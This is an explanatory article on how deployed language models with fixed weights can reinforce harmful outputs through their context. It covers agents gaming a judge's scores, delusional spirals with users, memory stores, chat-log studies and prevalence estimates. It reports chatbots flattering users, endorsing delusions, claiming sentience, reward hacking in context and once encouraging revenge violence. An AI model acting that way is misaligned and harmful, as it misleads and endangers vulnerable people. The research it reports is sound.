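# Feedback loops that reinforce harmful outputs in deployed language models without weight updates

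## How a model with fixed weights can reinforce its own harmful outputs

In a feedback loop, a deployed language model's output changes something, such as a score, a user's beliefs or a store of notes, that later returns as part of the model's input. If the returning material makes harmful outputs more likely, the model's behaviour can get worse over an afternoon, or over months of separate conversations, even though nobody has retrained it. Most public attention to the subject comes from reports of chatbot users who developed delusional beliefs during very long conversations. A less dramatic version had already appeared in agents (models that work through a task in repeated steps), whose ratings kept rising while their work got no better.

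### What stays fixed and what changes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in deployment, so every user gets the same weights and no conversation changes them. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) point out in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that providers do replace one version with another, sometimes without public notice. Anyone investigating a drift over several weeks should therefore check whether the model has changed.

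Although the weights are fixed, the context changes. The context is all the text the model works from when it writes a reply, including earlier turns, tool results and retrieved memories. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram et al., 2026) represents a reply to a prompt x as a draw from π_θ(· | x), where θ stands for the weights, and a reply with extra context c as a draw from π_θ(· | x, c). θ is the same in both expressions, and the loops discussed here work entirely through c.

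In-context learning is a model's adjustment of its behaviour to patterns in its context, with its weights unchanged. Mostly this is useful: show a model a few invoices in the right format and it will produce another. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out one way in which a fixed network can behave as though it had learned something. In a transformer, the standard architecture, an attention layer mixes information from the context into the current token and passes the result to an ordinary neural network whose first weight matrix is W. Write A(x) for the attention output when the token x stands alone, and A(C, x) for the output with context C. The block then gives the same result with the context as it would without the context but with W replaced by W + ΔW, where

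ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The two computations give the same result, but the hardware never performs this update. The formula shows that the change is temporary, because without the context the difference in the bracket is zero, and so ΔW is zero too. This is the simplified version for a single block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends an earlier form of the result to deeper blocks and to every token position. The mathematics does not show whether a given context does good or harm.

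In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a stretch of activity. Ten rounds of debate with another model shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs about moral dilemmas and safety queries by 54.7%, while web research on political topics produced a shift of only 1.7%. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that the content of the context matters more than its length. Such effects also have more room to develop now, since the original ChatGPT could work from about 3,000 words and some recent models accept more than a million tokens.

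### One turn of the cycle in three settings

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) set up a very simple agent loop in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One copy of a model, the author, edits a college application essay. Another copy, the judge, reads the new version against a rubric and sends back written advice and marks from 1 to 10. These enter the author's context, and the author edits again, five times over. The judge's message is the return path, the route by which an output's effect gets back to the model.

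The judge's marks are a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for how highly human readers would rate the essay. An edit that appeals only to the judge still earns high marks, and the next edit builds on it. This can lead to in-context reward hacking, in which the proxy score rises over repeated attempts even though the weights are frozen, while true quality stalls or falls or side effects grow. When GPT-3.5 did both the editing and the judging, the judge's marks stayed high while human ratings dropped in the final round.

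A conversation about a false belief can reinforce harmful outputs even when nothing scores them. In an example from Nicholls and colleagues, a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, over 116 turns with GPT-5.0 Instant. Lee speculated that reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot used the idea to interpret odd things he had perceived. Lee's next messages treated that interpretation as agreed and added new oddities. Those messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies then formed the context for its next reply. By turn 50, the two had a shared framework. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and joined in keeping a log of evidence, while Lee saw himself as a system administrator who could edit reality.

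A delusional spiral is a conversation in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising like this. Lee was an acted role, so the transcript is evidence of what a chatbot will go along with, but not of how a real person's confidence changes. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) introduced the term "bidirectional belief amplification" for this mutual process. In its roughly 300 simulations, which also involved no real users, paranoia in a simulated user's messages raised paranoia in the chatbot's, and vice versa.

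In such a conversation, the chatbot's reply can affect its later replies in two ways. It can influence what the user says next, and it also stays in the chatbot's context whether or not the user believed it. The usual explanation for the chatbot's part is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Sycophancy explains only some of it, because the second path does not run through the user.

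A chatbot's own earlier messages may influence its later ones more than the user's messages do. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots. It estimated how much earlier delusional messages raised the odds that each later message would also endorse a delusion. The chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.09 in log-odds, which roughly triples the odds. Its influence on the user averaged 0.38, the user's influence on themselves 0.39, and the user's influence on the chatbot 0.24. These are predictive associations, and an unmeasured cause, such as a topic that both sides keep returning to, could produce some of them.

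An experiment by Nam and colleagues found a similar pattern on controversial claims. Models reversed their usual stance in 28% of replies when the opposite view appeared as their own previous answer, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's. On coding problems, however, wrong suggestions from the user hurt performance more than mistakes presented as the model's own, so it remains unclear which source generally has more influence.

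Now suppose Lee closes the chat window. A memory system is software that extracts notes from past conversations and inserts them into later ones. It might save an ordinary-looking note such as "is documenting glitches in the simulation". The next morning, Lee asks for help planning his week. The software puts the note into the context, and the chatbot sets aside an hour a day for the glitch log. To Lee this looks like confirmation from a fresh conversation, and his pleased reply gives the software similar material to store. The note is the return path in this loop, and one cycle can take days. Nicholls and colleagues describe how persistent memory lets a chatbot hold a consistent stance over weeks or months, but they offer this as background and did not test it in their experiment.

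### Reinforcement, ordinary error and training

In all of these settings, reinforcement means that a harmful output becomes more likely because its own effects are in the context. If a model would give the same dangerous advice to the same question in an empty session, then repeating that advice forty times does not involve feedback.

Errors can accumulate over a long task without a feedback loop. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, even if no error makes the next one more likely. To separate this from reinforcement, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still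 below its starting level, which is an effect of long context rather than reinforcement. With more planted errors, accuracy at the same turn fell further, and this further drop is reinforcement in the sense meant here.

The effect also grows with repetition. When Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the history of three small open models, one mistake cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 10 to 42%, and five cut it by 24 to 62%. In both experiments the researchers wrote the errors in by hand, so the results test only how context affects output. However, Qwen3 models that reason at length before they answer showed no such effect in the bookkeeping task, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

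The word "reinforcement" can be confusing here because it also refers to a kind of training. In reinforcement learning, an optimiser uses a reward to change the weights, and the change affects every later user, even when the context starts empty. A feedback loop that runs through the context doesn't change the weights, so it lasts only as long as the model's outputs are kept and fed back to it.

### What a reset removes

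Removing the context should therefore remove the effect. A reset means starting again with some or all of the accumulated context removed. Many programmers have discovered this by accident, when a model kept proposing the same failed fix until they opened a new session and the next answer worked. Nam and colleagues begin with this story, which is an anecdote, but Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns reduced the effect of past errors in models that answer without extended reasoning.

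A reset fails when something outside the model brings the material back. The memory store can do this, and so can the user, who still holds the belief when the new session starts and may paste in the old transcript. If an agent's dialogue is cleared but the flawed draft stays in its working folder, the next attempt starts from that draft.

Telling the model that its earlier answer was wrong is a weaker measure. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examines cases where a model had correctly judged a draft in its context to be wrong. On Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-OSS-20B's performance remained strongly degraded. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than when they answered directly. So correction can work for some models, but the faulty text stays in the context and may continue to do harm.

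### How large a small push can grow

Some arithmetic helps here. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. Suppose one bad reply gives the conversation a push of size 1 towards further bad replies, and each full cycle passes on 0.8 of the push it received. The successive pushes are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, and their sum settles at

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If each cycle passes on 0.8 of the push it receives, the total effect is five times the first push, and most of it arrives within ten cycles. If each cycle passes on 0.6, the total is 2.5 times the first push, so weakening the loop by a quarter halves the total effect. If each cycle passes on 1.1, the push in the tenth cycle alone is about 2.6 times the first, and the total keeps growing until something limits it, such as the judge's score reaching its maximum of 10, the chatbot already agreeing with everything,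 or the user ending the conversation.

The share of a shift that remains after one cycle is the product of the shares passed on at each step. If a user takes up 0.9 of any shift in the chatbot's replies, and the chatbot takes up 0.9 of any shift in the user's messages, 0.81 of the shift remains. With a more suggestible user, the product could exceed 1 for the same chatbot. Testing the chatbot alone therefore can't show whether shifts will shrink or grow over a conversation.

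*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold of this kind for a group of users who share one AI adviser. Each user treats the adviser's view as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what the users told it, so users count their own opinions twice. The critical quantity is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's view and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. At 0.9 the simulated beliefs converged on the truth, and at 1.1 every run converged on something false. With a single user, the product exceeds 1 only if at least one side trusts the other's view more than its own, as a sycophantic chatbot or an overly trusting user might. This comparison is only an analogy, because the model describes populations and an AI that keeps learning from user preferences.

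In real loops, the share of an effect that carries over from one turn to the next varies. According to Mehta and colleagues, effects accumulate when the influence of one delusional message lasts longer than the time until the next one. They estimate that the chatbot's influence on itself takes about 2.5 of its own turns to fall by half, while the user's influence on the chatbot takes roughly half a turn.

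Harmful material in the conversation history can also make a model respond more safely. Nicholls and colleagues tested five models on the Lee transcript. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, however, responded more safely with the history than without it, because the accumulated delusional material worked as a warning.

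### Where to cut the loop

Breaking any one link stops the cycle along that path, and there are five practical places to do it.

- What enters the context. An operator can drop old turns, leave out failed drafts, or give the judge and the author of a revised text different histories. This acts on the transcript directly, which matters if the model's own earlier replies are the strongest influence on it.
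- What the memory system stores. A false belief that never becomes a note can't return by that route, and a note that someone corrects or deletes stops returning.
- How the model replies. Nam and colleagues trained small models on histories with deliberate errors in them, and accuracy under bad context rose by 43 to 60% compared with standard reinforcement learning. The gain did not reliably carry over to live attempts at self-correction, where the model must also be able to solve the problem.
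- How long the session runs. Fewer turns mean fewer cycles, but a cap can come too late. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of a persuasive conversation between 2 and 10 rounds, stated beliefs moved early, and it was the models' choices of action that kept shifting as the rounds went on.
- What the user does. Someone who shows the conversation to a friend, or puts the question afresh in an empty session without memory, brings in evidence that the loop did not produce. This gets harder with time, because clinicians, family and friends can come to seem less credible than the chatbot.

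## Finding suspected loops in real conversations

Often the only evidence of a suspected loop is a chat log that a user happened to keep. The log shows who wrote what and in what order, which is enough to identify stretches where a loop may be running. It can't show that feedback caused a belief to grow, because beliefs can also grow for reasons that never appear in the chat.

### What to look for in a log

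One sign of a loop is that the chatbot introduces or strengthens a claim, the user repeats it a few messages later as if it were settled, and the chatbot then builds on the user's version. A single alarming reply is weak evidence by comparison, since the model might have given the same reply in an empty session.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found many conversations of this kind with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked when they wrote the paper. Their tool, Clio, uses language models to label, group and summarise conversations so that researchers can study them without reading users' transcripts. In one group of conversations, users began by suspecting that somebody was watching them. They asked questions like "am I crazy?", and the chatbot answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users took each confirmation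 as proof and moved on to a larger conspiracy, often over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. The conspiracies grew to include relatives, colleagues and intelligence services, with technical glitches and coincidences of timing treated as evidence.

A reader of logs can look for the same signs: repeated requests for reassurance, ordinary events reinterpreted as evidence, and a story that keeps expanding to include new people and claims. It is important to check whether the pattern grows during the conversation. In most of the groups that Sharma and colleagues examined for distorted beliefs, the distortion got worse as the conversation went on. When users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages to send, the pattern usually stayed level. Those users may have been relying on the chatbot too much, but a level pattern isn't a sign of reinforcement.

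Reviewers can also mark every point where the user brings in outside evidence, such as a friend's opinion or a news article, and read how the chatbot responds, because a loop could have weakened there.

### Nineteen logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, FAccT 2026) is the most detailed study of real cases so far. It covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people whom AI has harmed emotionally.

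The messages were unevenly spread across participants and conversations. One participant supplied 121,415 messages, nearly a third of the total, while five supplied a single conversation each. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. Where the files recorded the model, it was GPT-4o 81% of the time and GPT-5 about 12%. To keep the heaviest users from dominating the results, the team calculated most rates for each participant and then averaged them.

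The team read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, which they later cut to 28. A code is a yes-or-no label for a single message, such as "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient". The codes cover sycophancy, romantic and platonic attachment, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Because there were too many messages to label by hand, the team used a version of Google's Gemini 3 model to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

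To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages per code, ten that the model had flagged and ten at random, and had three people judge each one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the people agreed with one another at 0.61, and the model agreed with their majority at 0.57. The model missed little, finding 183 of the 191 matches that the majority saw. But it also flagged 116 messages that the majority rejected. Some codes held up much better than others:

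| What the code marks | Average share of that side's messages | Flags the human majority confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies or claims it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
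| User expresses romantic interest in the chatbot | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

According to the study's figure for grand significance, chatbots told people in more than a third of their messages that they or their ideas had historic, cosmic or spiritual importance. This figure is one of the least reliable in the study. When three people checked 20 messages, a majority confirmed only four of the 13 flags, and all three never agreed that the code applied to the same message. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the real share would be about 12%, but a sample of only 13 is compatible with anything from about 3% to 23%. Searching for claims of sentience is much more reliable.

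A more serious limit for finding loops is that each code describes one message, and the labelling model was given only the three messages before it. Such a method can't detect that a claim has come back after fifty turns, however good the labels are. The codes can help a reader find parts of a log worth checking, but someone still has to trace the claim through the conversation.

### Which messages came before longer conversations

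Moore and colleagues also examined how much longer a conversation went on after each kind of message. For every code they fitted the equation

log Rₜ = β₀ + β₁Aₜ + β₂fₜ + εₜ

Here Rₜ is the number of messages remaining after message t, Aₜ is 1 if message t carries the code and 0 otherwise, fₜ is the fraction of the conversation already over, and εₜ is the variation the other terms don't explain. At the same relative position in a conversation, e^β₁ is the ratio of the number of messages remaining after a message with the code to the number remaining after a message without it.

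When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. When the chatbot claimed or implied sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. Claims that the chatbot had abilities it lacked, and messages that ascribed grand significance, were also among the seven strongest predictors of a longer remaining conversation.

At any given value of fₜ, the equation compares long conversations with short ones, because the number of messages left is a fixed share of the total. Halfway through a conversation, for example, it is half the total. The equation therefore can't show that chatbots keep people talking through romance and flattery, though they may. Romance may prolong a conversation, or it may mostly appear in conversations that were going to be long anyway, and Moore and colleagues allow for both. A better comparison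 would take conversations that had all reached, say, message 50, and check whether those with a romantic message by then went on for longer.

The team also found that within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as average to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This is evidence about one link, from the user's message to the chatbot's reply. But the average covers all the conversations, including those with no romance in them, so part of the increase arises only because romantic messages come in clusters.

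The figures on how chatbots respond to talk of violence also need careful reading. On their summary page, Moore and colleagues report that chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3% of cases where a user expressed violent thoughts, but the text of the paper gives 17%. The rate is based on 82 user messages, and a majority of the human annotators confirmed only three of ten flags for that chatbot behaviour. The individual replies are better evidence than the percentage, and some are appalling. In one, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards.

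Mehta and colleagues, whose estimates of mutual influence appeared in the previous section, are from the same research group and also studied 19 people, with almost the same number of messages. The two studies almost certainly draw on the same logs, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

### What a log leaves out

A conversation log can differ from the context the model received. ChatGPT exports each conversation as a tree, with a new branch wherever the user edited a message or asked for a new reply. Moore and colleagues kept one branch per conversation and dropped the hidden entries, which usually hold system instructions, tool results or other context that the user never sees but that can influence the reply.

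That was reasonable for counting messages, but an investigator looking for a loop needs the removed data. Suppose a user asks for a new reply four times and continues from the only one that agrees with him. If only that branch remains, the chatbot seems to have agreed at once. The discarded branches would show that the user selected the agreeing reply, and this selection is itself a return path. Similarly, a strange belief that seems to come from nowhere may have come from a stored memory in a hidden entry.

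The original export is much more useful than a PDF or screenshots. PDFs of chats have no timestamps, and for nine of the 19 participants the team couldn't tell which model had written the replies. Without dates and model names, nobody can rule out that a chatbot's behaviour changed because the provider replaced the model.

### A loop that carried over into new conversations

The paper summarises each log in a few sentences. One summary describes a loop in which a user engaged in repeated sexual roleplay with a chatbot and wanted its personality to persist despite the provider's safeguards. The user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve the personality, and it wrote one describing the character as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed".

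The user pasted this text into other conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior", and told the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

In this case the user pasted the chatbot's own writing into each new conversation, so opening a new window didn't amount to a reset. This may well have looked like independent evidence to the user, because the same personality seemed to return each time. A memory system can carry text over automatically. Anyone checking logs for loops should therefore compare the opening messages of different conversations and look for long recurring passages, especially ones in the chatbot's style.

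The summary doesn't include dates or describe how the chatbot behaved when the user left the text out. That comparison would show how much the text contributed.

Two other logs from the same study show different ways a spiral can start or continue. In one, the chatbot started it by explaining some physics wrongly, and the user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. When the user decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot responded with flattery. In the other, a user who believed in AI sentience brought in outside evidence, including articles and accounts from people they knew. Such evidence can interrupt a loop, but not if the chatbot gets to interpret it. Here the chatbot dismissed it and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others had worked hard to suppress.

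The chat logs are much more reliable than recollection because they record what both sides wrote. Journalists had already looked into some of the cases and referred those participants to the researchers, and their reporting supported the real-life events that the logs describe. But a log can't confirm what a user privately believed, and some of the material is roleplay that may or may not have been sincere. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot but apparently came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

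### What the companies' figures count

Nineteen cases cannot show how common such conversations are. Estimates come mainly from the companies that run the chatbots, because only they can search all the traffic.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figure. The company estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, this would be roughly 560,000 people. OpenAI called its analysis initial and warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved. It separately estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the two groups overlap.

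Anthropic's nearest equivalent comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They found "severe reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them, meaning that the chatbot confirmed delusional beliefs, for example by agreeing that there is a government plot, or provided fabricated information. This category includes conversations in which the user didn't believe what the chatbot said. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as the user stating a new belief or acting on one. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted the people they suspected, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret.

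The closeness of the two figures is a coincidence. OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of people, based on the state they seem to be in, while Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, based on what the chatbot wrote. A manic user whose chatbot responds well counts only in OpenAI's figure. A conversation in which a healthy user receives a fabricated claim may count only in Anthropic's.

Neither figure counts feedback loops. OpenAI's doesn't measure any part of a loop, because it would include people who were already ill when they first opened the app. Anthropic's covers the chatbot's reply, and the study's best evidence of a loop is its finding that most groups of distorted-belief conversations escalated. But that finding is indirect. A model described each conversation, software grouped the descriptions, a model summarised each group, and a model then classified the summaries. The researchers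 noticed during development that the summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts. They also analysed each conversation separately, so a belief that grew over three weeks of short chats would not show up as escalation.

Both sets of figures describe the last months of 2025 and the models of that time, and there is some evidence that the rates were changing. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, or for users handing moral judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot, rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models. But the rise was gradual, and the data can't distinguish an effect of the models from a change in which kinds of users left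 ratings or in people's willingness to confide in a chatbot.

### Why most alarms are false

If a company wants to find the affected users, not just count them, even a good detector will mostly flag people who aren't affected, because so few users are.

Take 100,000 users, of whom 0.07%, or 70, really do show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches 90% of these, which is 63 people. With 99% specificity it correctly passes over 99% of everyone else, but it still flags 1% of the other 99,930, or about 999 people. That makes 1,062 alarms, of which 63 are right, or about 6%. In general, with prevalence p, the share of correct alarms is

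p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

With 800 million weekly users, the same detector would raise about 8 million false alarms a week.

A more sensitive detector would barely help, since catching all 70 would raise the share of correct alarms only to 6.5%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would help much more, making about 39% of alarms correct. If a second detector of the same quality checked only the flagged users, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 85% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice the errors will overlap, because a short story about surveillance can trigger a false alarm in both. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to get their labelling model to distinguish roleplay from sincere statements.

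The other option is to screen a group in which the problem is more common. If, for illustration, 5% of people who had asked for help after a distressing conversation were affected, the original detector would be right in about 83% of its alarms. A tool can therefore be nearly useless for scanning all traffic but quite useful for sorting the logs that a support group receives. An alarm can reasonably trigger a small step such as a closer reading or a more careful reply. When only 6% of alarms are correct, though, an alarm is a poor basis for suspending an account or calling someone's family.

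The same arithmetic applies to the prevalence figures. A detector that wrongly flagged seven in every 10,000 healthy users would report a prevalence of 0.07% even if nobody was ill. OpenAI acknowledges this in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease and accepting some false positives to catch more real cases. But it doesn't publish the error rate behind its 0.07% figure, so outsiders can't correct for it.

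Sharma and colleagues report that their classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time. But there are only four levels, and a conversation that people rated moderate and the classifier rated severe would count as agreement. An earlier filtering step also dropped about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The true rate of severe cases could be higher or lower than 0.076%, and the researchers advise against treating their numbers as precise estimates.

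### Complaints, ratings and lawsuits

Some users report loops, usually afterwards or on behalf of someone else. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) searched the ChatGPT forum on Reddit for 73 words related to sycophancy, collecting 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from July to December 2025. They then counted themes by matching further lists of words, and found that about 2.56% of the discussion concerned delusions. Because of these methods, that figure isn't the share of ChatGPT users with such problems, or even the share of posts on the forum.

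The posts are more useful as descriptions. When one user told ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague, the chatbot praised the user's courage in raising it. The user later concluded that the slight had been imaginary and that acting on the advice would have made things worse. The chatbot had strengthened a mistaken belief, but the user stopped before bringing it back to the chatbot in a stronger form.

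Other posts are weaker evidence. One describes a friend with earlier mental health problems who became psychotic after several months of using ChatGPT, sent around long AI-written texts about alternate realities, and claimed that a mutual friend was a prophet. In another, the writer was only "nearly certain" that a man in a ruinous custody battle was taking advice from a language model. As far as the posts show, neither writer had seen the conversations. If an investigator receives a report like this, the next step is to ask for the log.

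Users may rate some harmful conversations more favourably than ordinary ones. In the feedback data from Sharma and colleagues, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average for conversations in which users had sent messages drafted by the chatbot and regretted it. People can tell when they regret a message, but a false belief seems true to the person who holds it, so a search that starts from negative feedback will tend to miss delusional spirals.

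Lawsuits have brought several cases to public attention. Moore and colleagues report that two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that include dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Lawyers write a complaint to win a case, so they can accurately quote the twenty most damaging messages out of twenty thousand and leave out the replies in which the chatbot urged the person to get help. The defendant can be just as selective. The full log is the useful part of a lawsuit for tracing a loop, if a court ever makes it public.

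### What may have come first

Suppose that a log is complete and shows a clear escalation. There are still several ways to be wrong about the cause.

The people in the detailed study selected themselves. They or their families believed a chatbot had harmed them, and they were willing to hand over very private conversations. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. That makes sense for a study of what delusional conversations contain, but it is partly why every log contains delusions. People who had similar conversations without being harmed wouldn't have answered the survey, and neither would people who still believe what the chatbot told them.

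The study has no comparison group either. Chatbots praised or encouraged these 19 people in 65% of messages, but the study doesn't show how often they do the same for a contented user who is planning a garden. If that rate is 10%, praise is a useful warning sign, but if it is 60%, praise is almost useless to an investigator. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe these participants and can't separate delusional logs from ordinary ones. Before using the codes for screening, an investigator would have to run them on long, harmless conversations with the same models.

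Some users may also have been ill before they used the chatbot. In 15 of the 19 logs, the labelling model flagged at least five messages in which the user mentioned a mental health diagnosis. This doesn't mean that 15 people had a history of psychosis, because the code also covers past depression and self-diagnosed ADHD, and human raters confirmed only six of ten flags. The researchers had no medical records to check who did. A psychotic episode can begin without a chatbot and make a user's messages increasingly strange, whatever the chatbot replies.

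Heavy use is just as hard to interpret. Sending three hundred messages in a night might feed a delusion, but it might also be a symptom, because people in a manic episode often sleep little and talk a great deal. Loneliness might also contribute to both the heavy use and the delusion. A long conversation is therefore worth reading, but its length alone is weak evidence of a feedback loop.

Logs can narrow these possibilities a little. An investigator can find where the belief first appears and check whether the user or the chatbot introduced it. Dated emails or messages to friends may show that the user already held the belief before the chat began. In that case the chatbot did not start the belief but may still have made it worse, and the log alone isn't enough to tell. To find out, the investigator has to change what returns to the model or to the user and see whether the next step changes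 too.

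## Showing that feedback is the cause

If a chatbot told every user that vaccines were dangerous, whatever they said to it, many would come to believe it without any feedback, and their logs could look much like those of people in a feedback loop. One way to tell the two cases apart is to keep the chatbot's error rate the same but make its errors independent of what the user has said. If fewer users then end up with false beliefs, feedback caused some of the harm. If just as many do, the chatbot's errors probably caused the harm without feedback.

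Mehta and colleagues point out that trying this on people who are becoming delusional would be unethical. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) instead simulated both sides of the conversation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their evidence covers the whole cycle, but only for simulated users and a simulated bot. The settings are simple enough that a reader can check many of the results by hand.

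### One round of the simulated conversation

The conversation is about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation, they are safe. The user starts with 50% confidence in each answer, and every round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
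2. The bot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards the falsehood.
3. The bot makes one claim about those facts. In an impartial round, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round, it makes whatever claim will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, true or not.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round starts from there.

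Suppose one day's facts are a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. If the user has just said that vaccines worry her, the impartial bot is equally likely to mention either fact, while the sycophantic bot mentions the allergic reaction or falsely claims that the study found a link.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given round is sycophantic. The bot has no access to the truth and isn't set up to promote any particular belief. It agrees with the user's latest message, so a spiral can build only if that agreement changes the user's belief and, through it, the next message.

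The user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives:

p₍ₜ₊₁₎(H) ∝ p′(reply | H) × pₜ(H)

Here H is one of the two answers, pₜ(H) is her confidence in it before the reply, and p′(reply | H) is how likely she thinks that reply would be if H were true. The sign ∝ means that the results for the two answers are then scaled to add up to 1. In the first set of simulations, she reasons perfectly but falsely assumes that every reply from the bot is impartial.

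Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user's confidence in the falsehood ever reached 99%. The threshold represents the point at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

### The control that breaks the return path

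The control bot also invents claims, but it ignores the user. With probability π it makes a random claim about one of the facts, and otherwise it behaves impartially. Its inventions can change what the user believes, but her belief can't change what it invents next. (A separate judge does a similar job as a control when an agent edits essays.)

A bot that made things up at random caused some catastrophic spirals, but the sycophantic bot caused significantly more at every rate above zero. Even at a rate of 0.1, it caused more spirals than a fully impartial bot, and at a rate of 1, half of the users spiralled. At that rate, the bot's replies carry no information about the truth, so users become convinced of whichever answer they happened to favour early on.

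For a fair comparison, the control should make at least as many false claims as the sycophantic bot, and under the paper's settings it does. A random claim is false half the time. If the sycophantic bot picks at random between equally flattering claims, a sycophantic claim is false 60% of the time when the user has stated the falsehood and 40% of the time when the user has stated the truth. Because the impartial rounds pull users towards the truth, the sycophantic bot's overall rate of false claims is no higher than the control's, yet the sycophantic bot deludes more people.

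The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. A bot that always supported the falsehood would make false claims only 60% of the time, yet it would convince every unwarned user without any feedback. A good control must therefore err in each direction about as often as the original.

With a real chatbot, an experimenter could do this by shuffling replies, so that at each turn the user receives a reply the chatbot wrote for somebody else at the same turn. Each reply should come from a different conversation. If one user received all of another user's replies in order, the sequence would already contain the effect of the loop, and in the model both users would end up with identical beliefs. Shuffling only works if everyone is discussing the same question in a fixed format, because people would notice the swapped replies at once in an ordinary conversation.

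### How a user gets to 99%

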